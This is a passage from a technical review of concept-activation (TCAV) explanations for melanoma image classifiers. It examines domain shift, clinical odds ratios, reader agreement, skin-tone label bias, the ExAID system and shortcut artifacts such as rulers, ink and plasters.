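|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCN20000 | 0.018 (0.063) | 0.020 (0.047) | 0.019 (0.052) | 0.026 (0.096) |
| HAM10000 | 0.013 (0.063) | 0.029 (0.238) | 0.023 (0.141) | 0.021 (0.226) |
| MSK | 0.024 (0.066) | 0.026 (0.106) | 0.030 (0.076) | 0.021 (0.068) |

The largest overall change in a median, 0.054, was for networks trained on BCN20000, with melanoma criteria and naevi. No single network in this combination changed by more than 0.052, and a median cannot change by more than the largest change among its networks. The comparison of medians therefore presumably includes Derm7pt, which Schwinghammer and colleagues plotted as a fourth target.

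The researchers conclude that the networks can apply their concept knowledge to new domains without the loss seen in their diagnoses. The small differences support a narrower conclusion, because TCAV uses the target images only to compute gradients, and the CAV always comes from Derm7pt. The test therefore does not measure whether a network can still recognise irregular streaks in images from another hospital. That would require expert labels for those images, which none of the three collections has.

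The choice of layer may also make the scores insensitive to the target images. Schwinghammer and colleagues tested the first flattening or regularisation layer after the last convolutional layer, but they do not describe the layers that follow. If those layers are affine, the score could not depend on the target images.

If each network's CAVs stayed the same for all three targets, as the notation implies, an affine head would make every difference exactly zero. All the medians in the table are above zero, so at least half the networks trained on each collection had a non-linear step after the tested layer.

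However, a head with only a few non-linear steps can behave almost like an affine one. Suppose the head has a hidden layer of three units, each of which is either active or outputs zero. When active, the units contribute 0.5, 0.3 and −0.2 respectively to the sensitivity for irregular streaks. The sensitivity is 0.6 when all three are active, and it is negative only when the third is active alone. A new camera could therefore change which units are active in many images without changing the TCAV score, which depends only on the sign of each image's sensitivity.

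The choice of training images mattered more. Networks trained on MSK had the lowest median for all four concept detection scores, whichever target they were tested on. We would expect this if the scores mainly reflect the network's weights and the CAVs, which do not depend on the target. It does not prove that the heads were nearly affine, because networks that used the criteria consistently across collections could produce the same pattern.

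Repeating the test with target images that contain no skin lesions would help to separate these explanations. If the concept detection scores stayed the same, their stability across dermoscopic collections would give no information about domain shift. Reporting how many individual runs scored exactly 0 or 1 and repeating the test at a middle layer would also help.

One exception was a network trained on HAM10000, in which the score for naevus criteria and melanomas changed by 0.238 between targets. This score is an average over three criteria, so at least one of them changed by 0.238 or more. Individual criteria may also have changed considerably in other networks, because changes in opposite directions cancel in the average.

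Schwinghammer and colleagues contrast the stable scores with earlier findings that classifiers perform poorly on unfamiliar images. They see the stability as an advantage for explaining diagnoses. But if a network's diagnoses get worse on another hospital's images while its TCAV scores stay the same, the scores do not help explain the decline.

### Other scores for melanoma classifiers

Some later work reports concept scores that look like TCAV scores but may measure something else. In *MelanomaNet*, Ilyosbekov (2025) trained an EfficientNet V2 network on ISIC 2019 and fitted CAVs for asymmetry, irregular border, multiple colours and large diameter. These criteria come from the ABCDE rule, a clinical checklist that also covers change over time. Each score describes a single image. The table shows the scores for a naevus and a melanoma that the network classified correctly, alongside measurements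 of the same lesions from separate image-processing software.

| Concept | Naevus: measurement | Naevus: concept score | Melanoma: measurement | Melanoma: concept score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetry | Low | −1.43 | Low | −2.77 |
| Irregular border | Low | −1.31 | Low | −0.33 |
| Multiple colours | High | +0.53 | High | −0.74 |
| Large diameter | High | +2.29 | High | +5.32 |

Ilyosbekov interprets a positive score as support for the network's diagnosis and a negative one as opposition, which would mean, worryingly, that asymmetry counts against melanoma. The scores may instead mostly reflect whether the lesion has the property, since the signs of seven of the eight scores match the measurements. A symmetric melanoma would then get a negative score for asymmetry even if asymmetry raised the melanoma logit.

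These scores are also hard to use as evidence about the criteria because some fall outside the range from 0 to 1. A TCAV score in the usual sense is a fraction of images, so these must be something else. In addition, the software measures diameter in pixels, so a lesion may count as "large" only because the photographer magnified it more.

TCAV scores can also follow the expected pattern when the CAVs are poor, as they did for the melanoma classifier of Nicolson and colleagues. CAVs trained with two different choices of negative examples differed in accuracy, but their TCAV scores looked similar. Scores that agree with the checklist are therefore weak evidence that the CAVs represent the criteria or that the network uses them.

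Aslam and colleagues do not report the direction for each criterion, so their tests on melanoma classifiers can neither confirm nor contradict the 2020 findings.

Rahman and colleagues provide the clearest evidence on whether a result for one network holds for another. For each classifier, they measured how far the TCAV scores for the seven criteria were from the random baseline, across two layers and several choices of example and target images. They compared these distances between classifiers using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two sets of values have the same order and about 0 when they are unrelated.

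| Method | Same architecture, different random seed | Different classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| TCAV | 0.32 | 0.07 |
| Regression of the logit on predicted criteria | 0.98 | 0.65 |

Retraining a network with another random seed changed most of the TCAV ranking. It hardly changed the results of the regression, which related each classifier's logits on real images to another model's predictions of the criteria. The retrained networks therefore seem to have responded to the images in similar ways, and much of the disagreement probably comes from TCAV itself. Part of the disagreement is known to come from the affine heads of half the layers tested in ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-B0.

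## Comparing the scores with what clinicians expect

Agreement between a classifier and dermatologists can mean three things. The TCAV scores can have the signs that textbooks predict, so that irregular streaks raise the melanoma logit and regular ones lower it. The scores can put the criteria in the same order of importance as clinicians do. Or clinicians can look at the results and find them correct and useful.

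Published TCAV tests of dermoscopic criteria have mostly examined the sign of each criterion's effect. In 2020, Lucieri and colleagues compared these signs with the medical literature, and the concept detection score of Schwinghammer and colleagues measures the same kind of agreement. Lucieri and colleagues did not compare their scores with clinical weights or report a test with dermatologists.

Agreement in sign is easy to reach. Suppose an analyst uses a pattern CAV at a layer with an affine head. The product w · v, which alone decides the TCAV score there, is then

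w · v = average melanoma logit of the concept images − average melanoma logit of the negatives.

In Derm7pt, images with irregular streaks are melanomas far more often than images without them, so this difference is positive for nearly any accurate melanoma classifier, whatever features it uses. The equality does not hold exactly at other layers or with other CAVs, but the two sets of images still differ in diagnosis.

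### The odds ratios behind the checklist

The ranking can be tested against the clinical weights in the 7-point checklist. Argenziano (1998) calculated the odds ratios behind the checklist's points from 57 melanomas and 139 atypical lesions that were not melanomas, in *Epiluminescence microscopy for the diagnosis of doubtful melanocytic skin lesions*. The online tutorial *7-Point Checklist* lists these ratios. Because the cut-off between one and two points is an odds ratio of 5, some criteria with similar ratios earn different points. Atypical pigment network, at 5.19, earns two points, and irregular blotches, at 4.90, earn one.

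Later studies give other values. Argenziano, Soyer and colleagues (2003), in *Dermoscopy of pigmented skin lesions*, had 40 experienced dermoscopists assess 108 lesions over the internet and calculated odds ratios from 85 of those lesions. Carrera, Marchetti and colleagues (2016), in *Validity and Reliability of Dermoscopic Criteria Used to Differentiate Nevi From Melanoma*, studied 477 lesions with 130 readers, most of whom regularly used dermoscopy.

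| Criterion | 1998 | 2003 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue-white veil | 11.1 | 2.9 | 2.3 |
| Atypical vascular pattern | 7.4 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Atypical pigment network | 5.2 | 9.0 | 2.8 |
| Irregular blotches | 4.9 | 4.0 | 1.9 |
| Regression structures | 3.9 | 5.7 | 2.0 |
| Irregular streaks | 3.0 | 6.1 | 1.5 (streaks of any kind) |
| Irregular dots and globules | 2.9 | 5.2 | 1.1 to 2.2, by type and colour |

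The rank correlation between the 1998 and 2003 columns is −0.5. If Argenziano had applied the same cut-off to the 2003 values, veil and vessels would have been worth one point each, while streaks, regression, and dots and globules would have been worth two points each.

Some of the differences are easy to explain. The 1998 analysis adjusted each criterion for the others, while the 2003 values closely follow the raw percentages. Vessels were rarely visible in the 2003 lesions, and the 2016 set contained few ordinary naevi, which makes every criterion look weaker. The order is different again in Derm7pt, where the counts by Nápoles and colleagues give raw odds ratios of about 16 for irregular dots and globules, 10 for irregular streaks, and 9 for both veil and atypical network. By contrast, *Super-High Magnification Dermoscopy in 190 Clinically Atypical Pigmented Lesions* reports no significant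 difference for irregular dots and globules, which appeared in 25% of the malignant lesions and 31% of the benign ones.

There is no single clinical ranking for a classifier to match. A classifier that gives little weight to blue-white veil is inconsistent with the 1998 figures but not with those from 2003, and that weight may be right for its training images.

### What to compare with an odds ratio

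Even if there were an agreed ranking of the criteria, TCAV scores would not be suitable for comparison with it. An odds ratio measures how strongly a criterion is associated with melanoma, while a TCAV score is the share of images in which the criterion pushes the classifier toward a diagnosis, however slightly.

Imagine a classifier that has learned the 1998 weights perfectly. Its melanoma logit would be a constant plus the natural logarithm of the odds ratio for each criterion present:

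The weighted sum gives veil the largest coefficient (2.41), followed by vessels (2.00), network (1.65), blotches (1.59), regression (1.36), streaks (1.10), and dots and globules (1.08).

Each criterion raises the logit in every image, so with accurate CAVs all seven TCAV scores are 1 and the criteria tie. In practice the scores would differ a little, because some CAVs are noisier than others. A criterion with many clear example images could then outrank one with a larger weight but few such images.

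The change in the logit when a criterion appears is a better quantity. In a network with a single melanoma logit, the logit is the network's log odds of melanoma, so a rise of 2.41 multiplies those odds by 11.1. The analyst should first check that the network's probabilities match the observed frequencies of melanoma, because an overconfident network exaggerates these changes.

An analyst can estimate the change by regressing the classifier's logits on expert labels for all seven criteria, then fitting the same regression to the true diagnoses of the same images. If veil has a coefficient of 2.4 for the diagnosis and 0.5 for the classifier, the classifier responds to veil less than veil's diagnostic value in that collection would justify. Using the same images avoids borrowing odds ratios from another set of lesions. However, the coefficients still measure only associations, and an unlabelled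 correlated feature could explain either one.

The other way is to change the criterion in the image. Rahman and colleagues trained an image generator with an adjustable setting for each criterion and measured how six melanoma classifiers responded. Changing blotches from absent to present raised the melanoma logit by 2.77 on average, and doing the same for regression raised it by 2.17. Converted to odds ratios, these would be about 16 and 9, well above the clinical values. But the blotch setting also changed other criteria. According to a separate concept model, it raised veil by 7.2 standard deviations and blotches by only 3.2, so the odds ratio of 16 can't be attributed to blotches alone.

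### How far experts agree on the criteria

The labels behind both the odds ratios and the concept sets depend on who looked. Studies of agreement often report kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

which is 0 when readers agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. The table gives kappa for the 40 readers of 2003 and for the five dermatologists whom Rodríguez-Lomba, Lozano-Masdemont and colleagues (2022), in *Concordance analysis of dermoscopic features between five observers*, asked to assess 200 images. Carrera and colleagues used the intraclass correlation, which has the same zero and maximum.

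| Criterion | 2003, 40 readers | 2016, 130 readers | 2022, 5 readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atypical pigment network | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| Blue-white veil | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Atypical vessels | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Irregular streaks | 0.32 | 0.21 (any streaks) | 0.45 (any streaks) |
| Irregular dots and globules | 0.34 | 0.06 to 0.14 | 0.38 (globules) |
| Irregular blotches | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.37 |
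| Regression structures | 0.46 | 0.11 | 0.47 |

None of these values reaches 0.5. The 2003 readers agreed better on whether to remove or monitor a lesion (0.53) than on any of the seven criteria. Each reader also agreed more with their own earlier readings than with other readers. When they looked at 20 of the lesions again, kappa for irregular streaks was 0.61.

Disagreement between readers matters more for a concept set than it may seem. Suppose two readers each mark irregular streaks in 25% of images, the share in Derm7pt, and agree with a kappa of 0.32. The second reader then marks streaks in 49% of the images where the first does and in 17% of those where the first does not. The gap is 32 percentage points, and it always equals kappa when two readers mark equally often.

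If the first reader labels the concept set and the negative set, the share of images in which the second reader sees streaks therefore differs by only 32 percentage points between the two sets. In Derm7pt, the share of melanomas differs by 48 points. In the simplified model used earlier, the CAV is 0.32S + 0.48D by the second reader's definition of streaks, so it contains more of the melanoma direction than of the streak direction. Derm7pt's own labels may be better than this, since its images come from a teaching atlas and may show the criteria unusually clearly.

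A network's activations may separate the images that one dermatologist labelled "irregular streaks" from the rest quite well, but the CAV then represents that dermatologist's labelling habits. Measuring accuracy on held-out images cannot reveal this problem if the same dermatologist labelled those images too.

Averaging the labels of several readers makes them more reliable. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k readers as kκ / (1 + (k − 1)κ), where κ is the reliability of a single reader. If κ is 0.32, three readers give 0.59 and five give 0.70. An analyst could also keep only the images on which most readers agree, but the set would then be smaller and made up of obvious cases.

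Averaging does not remove errors that readers share. Carrera and colleagues point out that a reader may first form an overall impression of the lesion and then look for criteria that fit. Labels made this way partly reflect the reader's diagnosis, so a CAV trained on them points more toward melanoma. To limit this, they asked readers only for criteria, not for a diagnosis. Their odds ratios were mostly lower than the earlier ones. This kind of reasoning may have inflated the earlier ratios, but the lesions in their study were also harder.

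### Labels that change with skin tone

Shared errors can also depend on the patient's skin colour. *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned* (Li, Bigliardi-Qi and colleagues, October 2026) audited SkinCon, a collection of 3,230 ordinary clinical photographs labelled for 48 concepts. After removing near-duplicates, it compared light and dark skin within the same disease. The odds that annotators had marked erythema, or redness, were 0.17 times as high on dark skin as on light skin (95% interval 0.08 to 0.23). If they marked it in 60% of the light-skin images of a disease, this ratio implies that they marked it in about 20% of the dark-skin images. They marked dark patches and pale patches more often on dark skin, with odds ratios of 6.2 and 4.5. Papules and scale, which annotators can recognise without relying on colour, showed no clear difference.

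Missed erythema is the most likely explanation, since redness is harder to see on dark skin, but the audit could not confirm it. If erythema had been missed more often on dark skin, independent captions by dermatologists should have mentioned it more often in the dark-skin images not marked for erythema than in the light-skin ones. That comparison had only 109 images and was inconclusive. The dermatologists also worked from the same photographs, so they could have missed the redness too. Part of the difference in pigment changes may be real, because inflammation leaves dark marks more often on darker skin.

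Li and colleagues did not test CAVs, but the effect on one is easy to work out. Take 100 light-skin and 100 dark-skin images of one disease, with erythema truly present in 60% of each, and suppose that annotators mark 60 of the light ones and 20 of the dark ones. The concept set is then 75% light skin and the negative set 33%. The negative set also contains 40 images with erythema that the annotators missed. With E for the erythema direction and L for the direction from dark to light skin, the pattern CAV is

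0.67E + 0.42L.

A classifier that ignores redness but responds to skin tone would appear sensitive to erythema. Of the SkinCon images with light or dark skin, only 17% show dark skin. With that share and the same labelling rates, the coefficient of L would fall to about 0.23.

A trained model may not help find suspicious labels. A concept model that Li and colleagues trained on SkinCon reproduced the pattern on unseen images, with an odds ratio of 0.25. Three automatic error detectors were worse at finding likely omissions of erythema than a baseline that used only the disease. An analyst can instead compare label rates within each diagnosis and skin-tone group, and balance the concept and negative sets for skin tone.

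SkinCon has no dermoscopic images, so its odds ratios do not apply to the seven criteria. But a similar problem could arise wherever a criterion's visibility varies. For example, a set for blue-white veil may contain more images from non-polarised instruments, which show the veil better, and its CAV would then partly encode the instrument.

### ExAID: from concept vectors to sentences

ExAID, a system that turns CAVs into written explanations for single images, is the closest this line of work has come to clinical use. Lucieri, Bajwa and colleagues (2022) applied it to a network they had trained to tell melanomas from naevi. They fitted each concept classifier 200 times on images from Derm7pt and PH2 and averaged the directions to get one CAV per concept.

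For a new image, ExAID measures how far the activations lie along each CAV and uses two thresholds to decide whether the concept is absent or has moderate or strong evidence. It then computes the sensitivity of the predicted class to each CAV, as in TCAV, but uses only the sign. The sentence explaining the diagnosis lists concepts with positive sensitivity as support and puts those with negative sensitivity after the word "despite". A separate map for each concept shows where blurring the image changes the concept's score most.

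In one published example, the network misclassified a melanoma as a naevus. The explanatory sentence listed streaks, irregular dots and globules, and blue-white veil as evidence against that diagnosis, which might well prompt a dermatologist to look again. In another example, the network misclassified a blue naevus as a melanoma, and the explanatory sentence supported the error by reporting a blue-white veil.

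The evaluation covered the first half of the sentence, whether the concept is present. On held-out images from Derm7pt and PH2, the average F1 score over "present" and "absent" ranged from 59% for regression to 79% for pigment network. On images from the 2016 and 2017 ISIC challenges, the score was between 50% and 57%, close to guessing. Lucieri and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to different labelling standards.

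These figures do not show whether the word "despite" is accurate, because a detector can find streaks correctly while the network ignores them. If only an affine head follows the chosen layer, the sign is the same for every image with the same predicted class, so the sentence cannot describe how a concept affected a particular lesion. Lucieri and colleagues left evaluation by medical experts in a real setting to future work.

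An outside group had examined an earlier prototype of ExAID. *Co-Design of a Trustworthy AI System in Healthcare* (Zicari, Ahmed and colleagues, 2021) describes three online workshops in which 35 experts, including doctors, lawyers, philosophers and engineers, discussed the prototype with its designers. The designers had meant it to give dermatologists a second opinion, but the team had not decided who would use it, and patients checking their own skin were still a possibility. The discussions led the team to redefine the system's purpose.

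According to the assessment, the prototype had also not undergone a clinical trial, and it was unsuitable for patients with darker skin tones because the training images included none. The assessment adds that dermatologists use information a dermoscopic image doesn't supply: how the lesion feels, where it is, and the patient's age and sex. In *Lessons learned co design of trustworthy AI best practice* (2021), Helga Brogger, president of the Norwegian Society of Radiology, highlighted two of its recommendations: to treat the system's aim as a claim that needs validation before deployment, and to involve patients at every stage.

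The workshops examined the design. Testing whether the explanations help would require a reader study in which dermatologists diagnose lesions with and without them. Some of the explanations should be deliberately wrong, because if readers find those as convincing as the correct ones, their approval is weak evidence about the classifier.

### When the scores and the checklist disagree

If repeated tests with balanced example sets show that a classifier hardly responds to atypical pigment network but responds strongly to something outside the checklist, it may have learned a shortcut or a useful sign that the checklist omits.

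The audit by DeGrave and colleagues gives good reason to suspect a shortcut. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026) applied an automatic method for naming a network's concepts to dermoscopic images and found that most of the concepts lay on the lesion's border and the surrounding skin. The concepts for melanoma included "surrounding redness" and "scaly patches". Location alone does not show whether a concept is a shortcut, since irregular streaks, a dermoscopic criterion for melanoma, also appear at the border.

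However, the checklist omits some strong signs of melanoma. In the 2016 study, marked architectural disorder (a disorganised overall structure) had an odds ratio of 6.6, more than twice that of any checklist criterion, and readers agreed on it better than on any of the seven criteria (0.43). In the 2003 study, asymmetry of the overall pattern had an odds ratio of 43.8. *Sensitivity, specificity and diagnostic accuracy* reports that structureless light brown areas had the strongest association with melanoma. It also reports that the checklist missed 21.8% of melanomas, while pattern analysis, a freer assessment of the whole lesion, missed 14.6%. In *Melanocytic lesions ≤ 6mm*, structureless areas had an adjusted odds ratio of 2.2, close to the 2.5 for streaks.

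Some dermoscopic signs may be hard to test with CAVs because experts can hardly agree on which images belong in the concept set. The five dermatologists in the 2022 study had a kappa of only 0.05 for structureless brown areas. A network could still respond to these areas consistently.

Editing the suspected sign out of images and measuring the change in the logit can show whether the classifier uses the sign. This doesn't establish that the sign is medically valid, because removing ink would also change the logit of a classifier that relies on ink. Testing validity requires new lesions with biopsy results, preferably from hospitals and cameras that contributed nothing to the training images. Several dermatologists who do not know the diagnoses would mark the sign and the seven criteria, and the analyst would check whether the sign still predicts melanoma among lesions with the same checklist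 labels. If the sign is a shortcut specific to the training collection, it should no longer predict melanoma in images from other hospitals and cameras, and the classifier should be less accurate on them.

Derm7pt has 80 pairs of a melanoma and another lesion with identical labels for the seven criteria, which allow a small first check of whether a classifier uses other information. If it used only the criteria, it would give the melanoma the higher logit in about 40 pairs. Doing so in 60 pairs would show that it uses other information, but not whether that information comes from the lesion.

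Clinicians may also not want a classifier to use a sign that reliably predicts malignancy in every hospital. In *Super-High Magnification Dermoscopy*, patients with malignant lesions were 65 years old on average and those with benign lesions 49. A classifier that estimates age from the texture of the surrounding skin would therefore predict malignancy better. But the dermatologist already knows the patient's age, and would count it twice by treating the classifier's score as independent evidence about the lesion.

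## Testing for rulers, ink, plasters and other artifacts

Doctors sometimes outline a suspicious lesion in ink before they photograph or remove it, so a classifier can learn from its training images to associate ink with melanoma. Winkler and colleagues (2019) studied such markings and found the fall in specificity from 84.1% to 45.8% described earlier. At these rates, 1,000 benign lesions would produce about 160 false alarms without ink and 540 with it. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* reports that a network made the same kind of error, rating several harmless naevi as more suspicious when there were markings beside them.

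Other artifacts can make a classifier miss a cancer. Coloured patches in the ISIC images mostly appear beside benign lesions. In *S²COPE* (2026), researchers pasted such a patch into images of malignant lesions that a classifier had got right, and it then got 74.9% of them wrong. After they filtered images with patches out of the training data and retrained the classifier, the error rate fell only to 59.9%. The filter had found 83.4% of the images with artifacts, so the classifier could still have learned from the rest. A bright foreign object might also disturb a classifier that has learned nothing about patches.

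### Inserting an artifact and measuring the effect

Researchers can study a shortcut more closely by creating it themselves. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) pasted a black circular border, like the edge of a microscope's view, into 20% of the melanoma images in ISIC 2019. They trained three networks on the altered collection and then pasted the border into every test image. In the table, a false positive is an image of a lesion other than melanoma that the network classified as melanoma.

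| Network | Accuracy without border | Accuracy with border | False positives without border | False positives with border |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 85% | 25% | 4% | 88% |
| ResNet-50 | 87% | 28% | 2% | 85% |
| ViT | 81% | 27% | 4% | 85% |

A much rarer artifact can have a similar effect. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde and colleagues put a timestamp on only 1% of the melanoma images, or a few dozen. The accuracy of a VGG-16 network trained on this collection fell from 82% to 28% when every test image had a timestamp.

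They also tested artifacts that occur naturally in ISIC 2019 by cutting them out of some images and pasting them into others. The accuracy of a VGG-16 network fell from 83% to 75% with plasters, 72% with rulers and 75% with ink. These figures are less precise because the software that located the artifacts sometimes cut them out badly.

The most direct test of whether a classifier responds to an artifact is to compare its output on the same image with and without the artifact. This requires a convincing way to add or remove the artifact, whereas TCAV needs only example images. The rest of this section covers how well a TCAV score can replace the direct comparison.

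### Concept sets from found images

The simplest concept set for an artifact is a set of images that already contain it. Several artifacts in ISIC 2019 have labels. Anders and colleagues supplied the original labels for plasters and rulers, and Pahde and colleagues distribute a larger set of annotations with the code for their 2025 study. According to *ICON decomposition*, these cover 184 images with plasters and 260 with rulers.

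Searching 25,331 images by eye is slow, so Pahde and colleagues used CAVs to speed it up. An annotator starts with a few known examples, fits a CAV to them and ranks the other images by their position along it. The annotator then checks the highest-ranked images, corrects their labels and fits the CAV again. This process found images with unlabeled rulers. It has a drawback if the analyst later tests the same network, because images whose artifacts the network barely represents will rank low and may never enter the concept set.

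Networks represent these artifacts clearly. Pahde and colleagues measured how well CAVs rank images by average precision, which is 1 if every image with the artifact ranks above every image without it. Across the layers they tested in VGG-16, ResNet-50 and ViT, average precision was 0.96 to 1.00 for plasters and 0.85 to 0.93 for rulers. A CAV that represented only the diagnosis could not score this high for plasters, because ISIC 2019 contains thousands of naevi without them. The CAVs that Nicolson and colleagues tested for dermoscopic criteria were much worse at detecting those criteria.

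A CAV can detect an artifact almost perfectly and still point partly towards a diagnosis. The labelled plasters in ISIC 2019 occur only in images of naevi. Suppose the analyst contrasts them with a random draw in which half the images are naevi. In the simplified model used for the criteria, the pattern CAV is then

P + 0.5V,

where P is the part that plasters add to the activations and V is the difference between naevi and other lesions. In any classifier that works, the melanoma logit falls along V. A classifier that ignores plasters could therefore get a TCAV score near 0, and the analyst would wrongly conclude that plasters make it miss melanomas.

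*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) contains an example of such mixing. Anders and colleagues fitted a CAV for coloured plasters and mapped which pixels moved an image further along it. At an early layer, the map was diffuse, and in one image part of it covered the naevus.

The analyst cannot balance the two sets by diagnosis for plasters, because there are no melanomas with plasters to include. The analyst can instead use only naevi as negatives, which removes V. But naevi with plasters may still differ from other naevi in the camera, the clinic or the patient's age.

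Rulers, by contrast, are associated with melanoma. The correlation in ISIC 2019 is only 0.18, mainly because rulers are rare. If melanomas make up 18% of the images, this correlation means that roughly 85% of the images with rulers are melanomas, compared with 17% of those without. The CAV therefore contains about 0.68 times the melanoma direction D. The coefficient for irregular streaks in Derm7pt was 0.48, so the ruler set is more confounded with the diagnosis than the streak set. Only about 40 ruler images show other lesions, so a balanced set could have at most about 80 images with rulers.

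### Why paired copies remove the confound

An analyst who can insert the artifact can avoid these problems by using each image twice. The negative set consists of n images without the artifact, and the concept set consists of copies of the same images with the artifact added. If x′ is the altered copy of image x, the pattern CAV is

average of a(x′) − average of a(x) = average of [a(x′) − a(x)].

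Both copies show the same lesion, so the two sets have the same diagnoses, dermoscopic criteria, skin tones and cameras. The effects of these factors cancel in the difference between the two sets' average activations, even if every image is a melanoma. This difference is therefore the average change that the artifact causes in the activations. A classifier-based CAV fitted to the same pairs can still deviate from this direction, as it did in the example with pale and dark lesions.

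Pairing also makes the CAV more precise. If an activation has variance σ² across images and a correlation of ρ between the two copies of an image, the variance of the average difference is

2σ²(1 − ρ)/n,

compared with 2σ²/n for two unrelated sets. With a correlation of 0.9, 50 pairs give the same precision as two unrelated sets of 500 images. This makes paired copies practical even for an analyst with few suitable images.

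Paired copies are harder to make for dermoscopic criteria, because an analyst can't paste irregular streaks onto a lesion as convincingly as a timestamp. Even for artifacts, the inserted version may not resemble the natural one. A pasted ruler can have sharp edges or the wrong lighting, and it may cover part of the lesion. The network may also respond to only part of what was inserted. Pahde and colleagues mapped the response to the circular border and found that the networks mostly used its edge, not the whole black area. A CAV for a pasted border with a crisp edge might therefore be of little use for natural images in which the edge is blurred.

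An analyst who has both kinds of image can check for this. If the inserted artifact is realistic, natural images with the artifact should lie further along the paired CAV than natural images of the same diagnosis without it.

### TCAV scores beside the measured effect

In *Reveal to Revise* (2023), Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues examined the internal features and heat maps of classifiers trained on ISIC images and found that the classifiers used plasters, rulers and ink in their predictions. *Navigating Neural Space* adds TCAV scores for the same artifacts and each classifier's accuracy on images with the artifact inserted, so readers can compare the two tests.

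In this experiment, Pahde and colleagues computed a separate direction for each image instead of using one CAV for all images. Each direction was the difference between the image's activations with and without the artifact. They computed the TCAV score over images that had the artifact and, as in the bird experiment, reported its distance from 0.5. The table shows the results for classifiers they had not corrected.

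| Network and artifact | Accuracy without artifact | Accuracy with artifact | Distance of TCAV score from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, timestamp | 82% | 28% | 0.14 |
| EfficientNet-B0, timestamp | 87% | 55% | 0.39 |
| ResNet-18, plaster | 84% | 79% | 0.47 |
| EfficientNet-B0, plaster | 87% | 82% | 0.20 |
| EfficientNet-B0, ruler | 87% | 85% | 0.11 |
| EfficientNet-B0, ink | 87% | 82% | 0.09 |

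For EfficientNet-B0, the artifact with by far the largest effect on accuracy also has the highest TCAV distance. But a higher distance does not reliably indicate a larger effect when comparing different networks. The timestamp lowered VGG-16's accuracy by 54 percentage points, while plasters lowered ResNet-18's by only 5, yet the TCAV distance for the timestamp in VGG-16 is less than a third of the distance for plasters in ResNet-18.

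The ResNet-18 result is easy to explain if the activations came from the end of the last block, where the network has an affine head. The sensitivity along an image's own direction is then

w · [a(x′) − a(x)] = h(a(x′)) − h(a(x)),

which is exactly the change in the logit when the artifact is inserted. In this special case TCAV and the direct comparison use the same quantity, but TCAV keeps only its sign. A distance of 0.47 means that the plaster moved the logit in the same direction in 97% of the images. Most of these changes must have been too small to alter the diagnosis.

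One possible explanation for the VGG-16 result is that the logit had levelled off in the images used for the score, which already have a timestamp. For example, the timestamp might raise the melanoma logit from −2 to 2, and so the probability from 0.12 to 0.88, while adding more of the same signal has hardly any further effect. The sensitivities at these images would then be close to zero and could have either sign, which would bring the score towards 0.5. Computing the score on the images without timestamps would test this.

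This distance leaves out the sign, which matters a great deal for artifacts. Ink that raises the melanoma logit leads to unnecessary operations, while a plaster that lowers it can lead to a missed cancer. An analyst should report the score itself and name the logit.

### A low score after correction

Some researchers use TCAV to check whether they have removed a shortcut. Pahde and colleagues fine-tuned VGG-16 with a penalty on its squared sensitivity to the timestamp CAV. They repeated this with CAVs computed by different methods, then measured the TCAV score again using each image's own direction.

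| CAV used in the correction | Accuracy with timestamp | Distance of TCAV score from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 28% | 0.14 |
| Logistic regression | 37% | 0.07 |
| Support vector machine | 36% | 0.10 |
| Pattern CAV | 69% | 0.10 |

Logistic regression gave the lowest TCAV distance, but the network still misclassified most images with timestamps. The support vector machine and the pattern CAV gave the same distance, but accuracy was 36% with the support vector machine and 69% with the pattern CAV. Each distance has a standard error of about 0.02, so sampling error may explain some of the differences between distances, but not the gap of 33 percentage points in accuracy.

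*Ensuring Medical AI Safety* reports a similar mismatch for the circular border. One method edits the activations of a trained VGG-16 so that an image's position along the border CAV no longer matters. It gave the best TCAV result of the methods compared, but accuracy on images with the border remained poor. Pahde and colleagues attribute this to the lack of retraining, without which the network could not learn another way to recognise the lesions. The network may also still respond to parts of the border that the CAV does not cover.

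### The ICON study: artifacts the network never saw

The experiments so far used classifiers that had learned a shortcut. A test for artifacts should also give a low score when the classifier has not learned one. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues tested this with VGG-16 networks and the ISIC 2019 dataset.

The researchers first removed 795 images that naturally had a microscope-like border, which they call a microscope-lens artifact, and divided the remaining 24,536 images into training, validation and test sets. They then made ten versions of the collection, with the artifact pasted into 0%, 10% and so on up to 90% of the melanoma images, and trained one network on each. The list of concepts had nine artifacts. Seven were natural, including plasters, rulers, ink and reflections, and two were inserted, the lens and a timestamp.

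To measure how much each network relied on the lens, they compared its balanced accuracy on its own version of the test set with that on images without the lens. Balanced accuracy is the share of images classified correctly for each diagnosis, averaged over all diagnoses. The difference rose from 0.2 percentage points for the network trained with 10% to 7.0 points for the one trained with 90%.

These differences measure something other than the much larger drop in accuracy that Pahde and colleagues found. Suppose a network recognises 70% of melanomas without the lens and all of them with it. If the lens appears in 40% of the melanoma images, the share it recognises rises by 0.4 × 30 = 12 percentage points. Averaged over eight diagnoses, this adds only 1.5 points to the balanced accuracy. Rane and colleagues measured 1.3 points for the network trained with 40%, so that network may have relied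 heavily on the lens. Pasting the lens into images of other lesions would have shown the harm.

### How the study scored the CAVs

Rane and colleagues compared their own method, ICON, with linear probes and two kinds of CAV, classifier-based CAVs ("classic") and pattern CAVs. The percentages they give for CAVs are not TCAV scores. They first rescaled each TCAV score T to

I = |T − 0.5| / 0.5,

which is 0 for a score of 0.5 and 1 for a score of 0 or 1. They then divided I by the sum of I over 18 variables, the nine artifacts and nine diagnostic classes. The result is a concept's share of the total.

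A share of 9% can therefore correspond to very different TCAV scores. An artifact with a score of 0.9 has an I of 0.8, which is about 9% of the total if the 18 values of I average 0.5. An artifact with a score of 0.65 has an I of 0.3, which is also about 9% of the total if the values average 0.185. If all 18 variables had equal values of I, each would have a share of 5.6%.

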